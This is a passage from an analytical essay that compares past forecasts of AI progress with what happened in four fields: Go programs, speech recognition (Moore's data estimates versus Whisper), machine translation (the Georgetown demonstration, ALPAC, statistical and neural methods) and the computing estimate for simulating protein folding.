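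Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 a larger version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a formal match and 3–2 in informal games with less thinking time. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records AlphaGo's May 2017 win over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

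### Fewer positions, more computing

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. That puts AlphaGo at roughly 100,000 positions a second or fewer. Hsu had expected a champion-level Go program to need a trillion positions a second, or 100 trillion in his full calculation.

AlphaGo nevertheless used far more computing than Deep Blue. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that the version that beat Lee used about 7,500 times as much. They multiply a hundredfold improvement in chips by a 75-fold increase in the number of processors. The 75-fold figure is rough because they didn't know the true count and counted each of AlphaGo's 2,248 chips as 16 of Deep Blue's processors. Some of those chips were Google's own neural-network processors,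 each with about 65,000 multiplying units, so the real figure may be much higher.

Together, the two comparisons imply that AlphaGo spent roughly ten million times as much computing on each position as Deep Blue did. Hsu had estimated that evaluating a Go position would take up to a million times as much computing as evaluating a chess position. He was right that evaluating Go positions well would take a very large amount of computing, but he wrongly assumed that the machine would also have to evaluate as many positions as Deep Blue had searched.

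His forecast also left out training. Training AlphaGo's policy and value networks took about four weeks on 50 graphics processors and depended on a large collection of human games. A forecaster who tracked only positions searched per second would have missed both resources.

### Does the forecast deserve credit?

Hsu's date was fairly accurate. He said a champion-level machine could be built within ten years, and AlphaGo beat Lee after about eight and a half. Most specialists were more pessimistic. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had worked on game programs for decades, said in the 2014 IEEE Spectrum article that ten years earlier he hadn't expected such a machine in his lifetime. Hsu's confidence in hardware was also partly justified. He guessed that the machine would need 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, which is close to the 7,500 times as much computing that AlphaGo used, although the two figures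 measure different things.

The case against Hsu is that his argument was never tested. Nobody knows whether caching would have worked, or how well a 12-ply Go machine would have played. He would have given the same date if Monte Carlo search and value networks had never been invented, and he might then have been wrong by decades. Ten years is also a popular guess. Simon made it for chess in 1957, and Coulom made it for Go in 2014. A laboratory that took Hsu's advice would have spent its money on the wrong chips and ignored Monte Carlo search, which became part of the winning program.

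Hsu therefore deserves credit for the date, if it is read as an upper bound, but not for the method. Fotland was more accurate about brute force, since no brute-force program ever mastered Go. But anyone who concluded from Fotland's judgement that computers were far from beating the best players would have been less prepared for 2016 than someone who believed Hsu.

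## Speech recognition: estimating the hours of recordings needed

The chess and Go forecasts estimated how much computing was needed, but in speech recognition the scarce resource was recorded speech. Programs learned how words sound from transcribed recordings, and more recordings nearly always meant fewer mistakes. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Roger K. Moore (2003) estimated that the programs of the time would need 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings to match a human listener. The systems he studied had learned from at most 140 hours.

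About twenty years later, OpenAI's program Whisper came close to professional transcribers in accuracy after training on 680,000 hours of audio. That figure agrees with Moore's estimate largely by coincidence.

### Hidden Markov models

Moore's figures apply to recognisers that use hidden Markov models, a technique from the late 1970s. *Reaching over the gap* (Scharenborg, 2007) describes how such a program works. It first reduces the recording to a series of numbers describing how much energy the sound has at each frequency. For every basic speech sound, such as the "k" in "cat", the program has a hidden Markov model, which treats the sound as a chain of a few states. Each state has its own probabilities for the numbers the program might measure. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the audio.

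A dictionary lists the sounds in each word, and a language model estimates the probability of a word from the few words before it. The program then searches for the sequence of words with the highest combined probability, so it can choose "two dogs" over "too dogs" even though they sound the same. It learns these probabilities from examples, so researchers wanted more recordings.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. On telephone conversations, a good recogniser had an error rate of 43 percent, compared with 4 percent for human transcribers.

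### Moore's straight line

Moore took his data from experiments by Lamel, Gauvain and Adda on broadcast news. They used an existing recogniser to produce the training transcripts. In one version of the experiment they used its output unfiltered, and in another they filtered it using closed captions.

Without filtering, the error rate fell from 26.4 percent with 8 hours of training audio to 21.0 percent with 140 hours. That is 5.4 points for a 17.5-fold increase, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase. The three results in between lie close to the same line if the hours are on a logarithmic scale. Extending the line gives

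error = 21.0 − 4.34 × log₁₀(hours/140)

The error reaches zero when the logarithm is about 4.84, at 140 × 10⁴·⁸⁴ hours, or roughly 10 million hours. Moore got his figure of 3 million hours from the filtered results. The measurements cover little more than one order of magnitude, and the extrapolation extends nearly five more.

In a second set of experiments, the same group trained systems on 10 minutes to 140 hours of audio. The results show how much the estimate of the hours needed depends on which data points are used. With human transcripts, the error fell from 53.1 percent at 0.2 hours to 33.3 percent at one hour, then much more slowly to 20.7 percent at 33 hours, 19.1 at 67 and 18.0 at 123.

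| Results behind the line | Hours at which the line reaches zero error |
|---|---|
| First dataset, unfiltered, all five points | 10 million |
| First dataset, filtered, all five points | 3 million |
| Second dataset, human transcripts, first and last points | 3,300 |
| Second dataset, human transcripts, last three points | 800,000 |
| Second dataset, machine transcripts, first and last points | 50,000 |

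Moore's own range for the second dataset was 600,000 to 800,000 hours, and extending lines through the later points gives figures that agree with it. It is sensible to use the later points because the rapid gains of the first hour had clearly ended by then. But the slope might have changed again at larger amounts of data, which nobody had measured.

Accuracy also depended on how much text was used to train the language model. When Lamel's group cut that text from over a billion words to 1.8 million, the error rate with 135 hours of machine-transcribed audio rose from 23.4 to 37.4 percent. An estimate in hours of audio alone therefore assumes a fixed amount of text.

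The shape of the curve affects the estimate even more than the choice of points. A straight line eventually predicts fewer than zero errors, so it can't hold indefinitely. A power law fits the five unfiltered results almost as well and never reaches zero. The straight line reaches 4 percent, Lippmann's figure for human error on telephone speech, at about 1.1 million hours, while the power law reaches it at about 140 billion.

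### A lifetime of listening

Moore estimated that people hear about 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. The adult figures are rough, because he found no published data and had to guess how much of the day people spend in conversation. His estimates of the speech a recogniser would need therefore came to between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. A recogniser trained on as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong.

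Children learn without transcripts, though they also see what people are talking about. Moore concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory way to reach human performance, and that the field needed "a change in approach that would alter the slope". Moore's *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), an earlier version of the argument, called more specifically for "more structured models" that would make better use of existing recordings.

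He gave no date and no growth rate for the supply of data, so his figures describe only what hidden Markov models would need, not when machines would match people.

### What specialists expected

Specialists did give dates. At a 1997 workshop on speech recognition, Moore asked those attending when each of twelve things would happen. One was a machine matching the accuracy of the average human transcriber. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, recalls that the participants agreed not to publish the answers because of their possible effect on funding agencies. He repeated the survey every six years, and from 2003 he also asked when most recognisers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the median answers:

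| Survey | Respondents | Human-level accuracy | Answered "never" | Hidden Markov models abandoned | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% | Not asked | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% | 2040 | 41% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% | 2033 | 29% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% | 2025 | 9% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% | 2025 | 0% |

In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the expected date for human-level accuracy moved fifteen years later. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for another 25. The medians are more useful than the averages because a few people gave dates as late as 3001, which raised the 1997 average for human-level accuracy to 2046.

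The 2003 answers are odd given Moore's paper of the same year, in which he calculated that hidden Markov models would need at least several lifetimes of speech to reach human-level accuracy. The median respondent expected that accuracy ten years before the field gave up those models, and 41 percent thought the field would never give them up. Either the specialists expected somebody to collect that much audio by 2030, or they weren't thinking about data requirements when they chose a date.

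By 2015 deep learning had begun to change respondents' minds. According to Moore and Marxer's 2016 paper, some noted that companies already claimed human-level results on particular tasks.

### Parity with 2,000 hours

From about 2009 to 2012, researchers began to use deep neural networks in place of the part of the recogniser that scored sounds. They kept the hidden Markov model, which linked the sounds into words. They then developed better networks, including recurrent ones that could use a longer stretch of audio, and used neural language models for much of the word prediction.

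In 2016 Microsoft announced that a system of this kind had matched people at transcribing telephone speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues trained it on 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, as they report in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Moore's figures are 300 to 5,000 times larger. To compare the system with people, the team added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without comment. On Switchboard, a set of conversations between strangers on an assigned topic, the system got 5.8 percent of words wrong and the transcribers 5.9 percent. On CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat freely, the system got 11.0 percent wrong and the transcribers 11.3 percent.

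IBM disputed the human figures. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers listen to each recording several times and a fourth check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's own system, trained on 1,975 hours, had error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 percent, better than Microsoft's but worse than the best transcriber's. The IBM team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data.

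Whether the machines had reached parity therefore depended on how hard the human transcribers tried. Moore and Marxer's survey asked about the average transcriber, and by that standard Microsoft could reasonably claim parity on telephone calls. But *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a 2019 comparison on the kind of material Moore based his estimate on, still found a significant gap between people and machines.

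Both systems still used hidden Markov models as a framework, so the change of method was only partial, but it greatly reduced the audio needed to reach a given error rate. One of Microsoft's networks got 7.7 percent of words wrong on Switchboard after training on 300 hours of recordings. The 43 percent error rate Lippmann reported came from the same collection of calls, which then held at most 240 hours.

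The evidence that the networks changed the slope, as Moore had hoped, is weaker. When Microsoft increased the training audio for that network from 300 to 2,000 hours, its Switchboard error fell from 7.7 to 6.6 percent, a cut of about a seventh. Moore's line implies a cut of about a sixth for the same increase, starting from an error of 21 percent. On CallHome, the network's error fell by about a quarter. These figures are only suggestive, because they compare just two amounts of data and come from different kinds of speech than Moore's. They fit better with a method that lowered the whole curve than with one that made extra data much more useful.

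### Learning from the web

End-to-end training replaced the remaining framework, including the separate dictionary and hidden Markov models, with a single network that learns to turn audio directly into text. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, an early example, reached an error rate of 5.3 percent in 2015 on clear recordings of people reading aloud, compared with 5.8 percent for people. Its developers suspected that little room for improvement remained on such speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that the best error rate on the same test later fell to 1.4 percent.

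Other researchers found ways to use audio without transcripts. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 first learns general patterns from raw recordings, then learns to transcribe from a smaller amount of transcribed speech. By 2021 researchers had applied this approach to as much as a million hours of untranscribed audio. But a network that learns to transcribe from one collection of recordings may do badly on others. A version of wav2vec 2.0 got 2.7 percent of words wrong on the read-aloud test and an average of 29.3 percent wrong on 13 other sets of recordings.

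To train Whisper, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI collected audio from the internet that already had transcripts. Many of the transcripts were poor, and some came from other speech recognisers, so the team wrote filters to remove the worst. Lamel's group had used captions similarly in 2000, on a scale thousands of times smaller. Whisper's 680,000 hours included 117,000 in languages other than English and 125,000 of foreign speech with English translations, which leaves about 438,000 hours of English transcription. The team used a standard Transformer so that any gains would come from the data and not from a new design.

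Whisper matched wav2vec 2.0's word error rate of 2.7 percent on the read-aloud test without training on that collection, and averaged 12.8 percent on the other 13 tests. On 25 varied recordings, including broadcasts, calls and meetings, four human transcription services beat Whisper by less than one percentage point. A fifth service, whose transcribers had computer assistance, beat it by 1.15 points.

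In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native speakers of British English with several recognisers under harder conditions. They added either a steady hiss or pub noise to the sentences, some of which were spoken through face masks. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it was on par with them, according to UZH News' *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. People who couldn't make out a sentence tended to write down fragments, whereas Whisper often completed it with the wrong words.

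Some tests are less favourable. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of Arabic listeners, cites an experiment with second-language English in which the large Whisper model matched people only when the noise was fairly low. It also cites a finding that echoes alone add 2 to 16 points to Whisper's error rate, depending on model size.

Depending on the test, machines reached the level of an ordinary transcriber between 2016 and 2024. The 1997 survey's median forecast of 2020 falls within that period. Specialists in 2003 and 2009 had more evidence but gave less accurate dates, and those in 2021 still expected it to take another nine years.

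### Was the required amount right after all?

According to UZH News, the default Whisper system learned from more than 75 years of audio, and the version that beat human listeners learned from more than 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours. Both amounts are within Moore's range. Perhaps he was right about the number of hours, and only the cost per hour changed.

The cost of getting transcripts certainly fell. IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours for a first pass on each hour of speech, and about two more for checking. At that rate, carefully transcribing the 680,000 hours of audio that OpenAI used would take about 5,000 people a full year. OpenAI instead used captions that other people had already written. A forecaster in 2003 who assumed that every hour would need a professional transcriber would have greatly overestimated the price of Moore's millions of hours.

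The estimate of hours is harder to defend, because Moore's range is for an error rate approaching zero and Whisper's error rate was far above that. Zero may not be possible, since some speech is ambiguous and the reference transcripts contain mistakes. *GigaSpeechBench* (June 2026) reported error rates of about 6 to 28 percent for Google's Chirp 3 on English recordings from twelve subject areas. For a human-level goal of 4 percent, Moore's first dataset gives roughly 300,000 to 1.1 million hours, about an eighth of what it gives for zero. Whisper's 680,000 hours happen to fall within that narrower range too.

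But developers can use far more data than the method needs. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized versions of Whisper on fractions of the full collection and measured the average error rate on 12 English tests. It fell from 30.5 percent with 3,405 hours to 10.9 percent with 54,486. Training on all 681,070 hours, more than 12 times as much audio, lowered it only to 9.9 percent, though the extra audio helped more with other languages. They couldn't tell whether the networks were too small and too briefly trained to benefit from the extra audio, or whether more data had stopped helping much.

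A straight line fitted to those results gives very different estimates depending on which points it passes through. Drawn through the two smallest training sets, with 3,405 and 6,811 hours, it reaches zero error at about 24,000 hours, but the measured error with 27,243 hours was still 12.3 percent. Drawn through the two largest, it reaches zero only after several trillion years of audio. Moore's method of extrapolation would have failed badly on Whisper, giving an estimate either far too low or far too high, so the rough match between Moore's estimate and the amount of data Whisper used is weak evidence that the method was sound.

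Nobody has trained a traditional hidden Markov recogniser on millions of hours, so Moore's claim about that method remains untested. The telephone results show that a few thousand hours were enough for a different method when the training recordings closely resembled the test. Whisper needed far more audio to handle speech of every kind, but still got 13.8 percent of words wrong on Switchboard, more than twice the error rate of Microsoft's specialised system. A single estimate of the hours needed for "human-level speech recognition" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which speech the machine must handle and whether it may train on similar recordings.

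Moore's advice to look for another method was better than his estimate of the hours needed, though he expected the new method to need less data. Microsoft's networks did need less, but OpenAI got its results by training a standard network on more data. It had found a cheap source of the data that Moore had thought it unwise to rely on.

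## Machine translation: comparing machine and human costs

Skilled labour was the scarce resource in the early decades of machine translation. Linguists wrote the rules by hand, typists punched Russian text onto cards, and editors corrected the output. In 1966 a committee advising the US government added up these costs and found that human translators were cheaper. The committee was right about the systems it assessed, but later systems learned to translate from existing text, so most of the costs it counted do not apply to them.

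### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian, and the machine printed its translations almost at once. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a system with only six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings.

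One of the program's rules selected between two meanings of a word stem. The Russian stem "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal", depending on its ending, so its dictionary entry carried a code that made the program check the next entry. The program printed "angle" if that entry was the ending "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Other rules swapped neighbouring words. The program looked only at adjacent items and never chose among more than two English equivalents. The sixty or so sentences it translated included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

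Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machines might be translating in important fields "five, perhaps three, years hence". The New York Herald Tribune reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins is not sure that the figure came from Dostert. Vocabulary would grow 80-fold, but the number of rules only about 17-fold. In effect, this forecast estimated cost by the number of rules needed.

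The demonstration couldn't support that ratio, because its designers had fitted many of the codes to the sentences they planned to show. Six rules that handle sixty chosen sentences are weak evidence of how many rules the next sixty would need. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

### What ALPAC priced

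Three US government agencies had paid for about a decade of this research when they asked for an outside review. The result was ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). ALPAC was the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. It imagined an agency whose 50 analysts each read 1,000 words of Russian a day, or 11 million words a year, and estimated what it would cost to supply them with English:

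| Type of translation | Quality, according to ALPAC | Cost per year | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 | $40 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 | $32 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 | $22 |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 | About $8 |
| Machine output, corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 | $36 |
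| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 | $28 |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent texts to specialists who translated part-time at home. The glossary figure is a rough estimate based on trials in Germany and Luxembourg. In the German trial, translators who had to look up technical terms themselves took 66 percent longer on average than those with a printed list.

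Typing and editing cost more than computing. Uncorrected output cost $7.63 per 1,000 words, $3.21 for the computer and the rest for typing. For corrected output, editing made up 31 percent of the cost and assembling the final pages another 40 percent. Free computing would have cut the price of a corrected translation by less than a tenth, so the steady fall in computing prices that helped the chess programmers could lower that price only slightly.

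Uncorrected output was cheap to produce but slow to read. ALPAC put both effects into one formula for the saving on 1,000 words:

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Human translation cost $21.60 per 1,000 words at the Joint Publications Research Service, $13.97 more than machine translation. But each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours, or about five minutes, to read the machine version, which came to 80 cents at $10 an hour. With 18 or more readers, the extra reading time therefore cost more than the machine saved. One agency made 175 copies of about 90 percent of its translations. If each copy had one reader, using machine translation for those documents would lose about $126 per 1,000 words.

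Even if machine translation had been free, the break-even point would have risen only to 27 readers. Reading time mattered far more. ALPAC assumed that machine output took twice as long to read, but in another experiment it cited, readers were only 21 percent slower. If that means 21 percent more time, the break-even point moves to about 83 readers. Those readers also understood 25 to 29 percent less, which the formula does not include. Under either assumption about reading time, human translation was the better choice for a document with 175 readers.

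### Quality, speed and demand

For its main quality test, ALPAC had the psychologist John Carroll compare three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard students rated sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without knowing where each came from. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study.

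The committee also asked 23 translators to translate one passage and correct a machine's version of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But the four fastest translators worked about a third slower when correcting, while the four slowest worked slightly more than a third faster. At the Air Force's translation centre, machine-translated documents took 109 days on average to come back, mostly because of editing, production and queues.

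ALPAC found no shortage of translators that would justify machine translation research. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, and its agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, estimates that only $12–13 million of that went to machine translation research in the United States.

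The demand estimate is the weakest part of the comparison. It covered US government readers, mostly of Russian science, at the prices of the time. ALPAC had evidence that cheaper translation would find more readers, because a programme that supplied free translations received five times as many requests as it could fill. The committee dismissed this evidence on the grounds that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That was a fair reason not to hire more translators, but a poor way to judge the value of a machine that could translate for almost nothing. Hutchins makes the related criticism that the committee overlooked the needs of international business.

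### What ALPAC left open and what happened to funding

ALPAC wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It thought a sudden success very unlikely but didn't rule one out. Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day and that cheaper computers would make it economical. He said researchers first needed basic knowledge about language, and nobody could tell how long that would take.

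The committee therefore estimated the cost of the current method and did not predict when a better one would arrive. It recommended support for practical aids to human translators and for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

According to Hutchins, the public and other scientists took the ALPAC report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and substantial US funding stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a small number of American institutions still had projects. ALPAC didn't cause all of this decline, because Georgetown had received no money since 1963 and projects at three other universities had ended by 1964. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Still, the report led people to judge the whole field by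 one disappointing method. Hutchins notes that researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress.

### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first full-time researcher in machine translation, had already made a much stronger claim than ALPAC's. By 1960 he thought the field's main goal was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) describes a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Any reader picks the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do so.

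Bar-Hillel argued that readers understand the sentence because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. He said that a dictionary doesn't contain this knowledge, and that a longer passage doesn't help a machine that lacks it. When some colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing facts, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that even this would not be enough, because people can infer an unlimited number of new facts. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine.

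He accepted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but argued that as long as they turned up occasionally, machine translation would need an editor to match human quality. He also warned against measuring progress by the share of ambiguities already solved. A program might reduce the possible readings of a 20-word sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty and seem nearly finished, although resolving the rest would take many times the effort already spent.

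Bar-Hillel was right that good translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply it. In a longer survey from the same year, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he came close to the idea that machines could learn it when he wrote that only machines able to learn could produce consistently good translations. Yet in the same survey he criticised researchers for wasting time on language statistics and insisted that a machine should never choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent.

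### Statistical translation

In the late 1980s, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM did almost exactly what he had advised against. Some of them had earlier helped bring statistics into speech recognition. They took the records of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French, and used matching sentences to estimate how often a word in one language corresponds to a word in the other.

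Their approach is known as the noisy-channel model because it treats the foreign sentence as a garbled version of the sentence the program is trying to recover. Given a source sentence s, the program searches for the target sentence t with the highest value of

P(t) × P(s | t)

The first factor, the language model, is the probability that anyone would write t. Researchers can estimate it from ordinary text in the target language, which is far more plentiful than translations. The second factor, the translation model, is the probability of s given t.

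The formula can translate "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's sentence. In French, a writing pen is "un stylo" and a playpen is "un parc", which also means a park. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the translation model gives "pen" a probability of 0.8 for "stylo" and only 0.02 for "parc", but "dans le parc" is 100 times as common in French text as "dans le stylo". Multiplying probability by frequency then favors "parc" by 2 to 0.8, so the program correctly chooses it. But it does so because French writers often mention parks, and it might well also choose "parc" when translating "the ink is in the pen".

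In an early test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the IBM team judged 48 percent of 73 translated sentences acceptable. Correcting the whole output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type the translations from scratch. The quality was modest, but the costs differed in kind from those ALPAC had counted. Parliament's translators had already done the most expensive work, and extending the system to another language pair required a collection of matching texts instead of years of writing rules. Rare languages remained hard to translate because they had few such texts.

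### The price of a doubling

In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google measured how much statistical translation improved with a larger language model. Their largest model was trained on about 2 trillion words of web text. It stored 300 billion different sequences of up to five words, and building it took 1,500 computers about a day.

The translations were scored with BLEU, which compares the words and short phrases in a machine's output with those in human translations and is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. Each doubling of the language-model data added roughly half a point when the data was news text, but only about 0.15 points when it was general web text.

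These figures make it easy to forecast how much text further improvement would require. At half a point per doubling, an improvement of five points takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much text. At 0.15 points per doubling, it takes 33 doublings, or about ten billion times as much, which is more than people have ever written when the starting point is 2 trillion words. A forecaster in 2007 could have concluded from good measurements that statistical translation was approaching its limit. That would have been a reasonable view of the language model, but as a forecast for translation in general it would have been out of date within a decade.

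### Neural translation

Neural translation replaces the separate models of statistical translation with one network that reads the source sentence and writes the translation word by word. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google reached a BLEU score of 34.8 from English to French with such networks. A standard statistical system scored 33.3, and the best one scored 37. In the same year Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention, which lets the network use the most relevant source words as it writes each new one. Google began switching its public translation service to neural networks in 2016, after a test on isolated, fairly simple sentences in which raters found about 60 percent fewer errors on average than with the old system.

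Neural translation improved faster than statistical translation as training data grew. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds of system on the same English–Spanish texts. With about 400,000 words, the statistical system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6, too low to be useful. With 24 million words the neural system was slightly ahead, by 25.7 to 24.7, and with 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Over that last sixteenfold increase, each doubling of the data added about 1.35 points to the neural score and 0.9 to the statistical one. Adding a very large language model raised the statistical score to 30.4, still below the neural system's.

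An early comparison on a small collection of text would therefore have ranked the two methods in the wrong order. The neural system also did not need the giant table of word sequences, but training it took plenty of matching text and a lot of computing. Google used 96 graphics processors for about six days to train one basic model.

### Large language models

Developers train large language models mainly on general text, and the models learn to translate along with everything else. Translation has no separate training cost unless somebody wants a specialised system. The remaining cost is running the model, which developers charge for by the token, a word or part of a word. At $10 per million tokens, translating 1,000 words costs one or two cents. ALPAC's typists alone cost more than $4 for the same amount of text, in 1960s dollars.

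These models can also process a whole document at once, so they can use the earlier mention of a toy box when translating "pen". Current models translate Bar-Hillel's passage correctly and can explain that a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. This is weak evidence, since linguists have been discussing the sentence in print for over sixty years and the discussion is probably in the models' training data. Their performance on new texts is a better test, and it leaves little doubt that a machine can learn much of the necessary knowledge from text.

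Another warning in Bar-Hillel's survey has held up better. He worried about machines that produced smooth, grammatical text with an occasional wrong sentence, because readers would have no sign of the error. With the clumsy output of the 1960s, readers could at least see where it needed checking.

### The latest WMT results

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the best-known comparison of translation systems, and its organisers have had to keep making the test harder. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the era of language models had arrived but translation was "Not Solved Yet". In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to "Easy Test Sets". According to *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's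 paper on its translation model, the best systems have mostly solved the older WMT24++ test, but the 2026 test is significantly harder.

*In the Blind* (2026) reports that human annotators marked 561,481 errors in translations by 48 systems and graded 49.1 percent of the errors as major. The total includes weak systems as well as strong ones, so it doesn't show how far the best systems are from a good human translator.

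*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) bears more directly on that question. It ranks human and machine translations using scores from FACET, an automatic judge based on a language model. People who corrected a machine's draft came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3. People who translated from scratch ranked between 8th and 20th, with an average of 13.3, well behind strong general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5.

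The second result needs more caution than the first. FACET's developers point out that their judge may rate polished work higher than a first draft, but it may also be biased towards translations that stay close to the structure of the original and against the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. Only human judgements can distinguish between the two explanations. If the ranking holds up, the best translations in 2026 came from the combination of machine and editor that Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960 and that ALPAC found no faster than ordinary translation.

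## Protein structure: pricing a simulation of folding

In December 1999, IBM announced that it would spend $100 million on a much faster computer called Blue Gene. Its first task would be to simulate how a protein folds, and IBM's scientists published a detailed estimate of the computing required. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating folding.

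### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The order of the amino acids determines the shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order cheaply from genes, but finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take years, so they have tried for half a century to compute the shape from the order.

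In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal showed why a blind search for a protein's folded shape would fail. A chain of 150 amino acids can rotate around about 300 of its bonds. If each bond had ten settings, the chain would have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, the figure that Thompson and colleagues quote for a protein of moderate size. A computer that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need 10²⁸⁷ seconds to try them all. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

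Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so Levinthal concluded that they don't search at random. His count of possible conformations shows how large a random search would be, but neither proteins nor programmers use that method, so the count is poor evidence of how hard the problem is.

### IBM's estimate for one fold

IBM planned to use molecular dynamics. A molecular dynamics program stores the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, then repeats the process. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because some bonds vibrate once every ten femtoseconds.

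Allen, Almasi and colleagues (2001), in *Blue Gene*, set out the project. Meiron, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *High Performance Biocomputation*, a review for the US Department of Energy, reproduce the IBM paper's estimate:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time to simulate | 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 100 microseconds |
| Length of one step | 10⁻¹⁵ seconds |
| Number of steps | 10¹¹ |
| Atoms in the protein and water | 32,000 |
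| Interactions to calculate per step | 10⁹ |
| Instructions per interaction | 1,000 |
| Total instructions | 10²³ |

Blue Gene was supposed to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, or one petaflop. At that rate the simulation would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. Popular accounts often said one year, but the estimate was uncertain by much more than a factor of three.

The billion interactions come from pairing each of the 32,000 atoms with every other. Most programs calculate individual forces only between atoms within about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) of each other and use a grid to approximate the electrical forces from farther away. An atom in water has roughly 400 neighbours within that distance, which makes about 7 million pairs. The grid adds some work, but R could still fall by a factor of up to 150. Meiron and colleagues thought such shortcuts would bring little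 benefit for a system this small.

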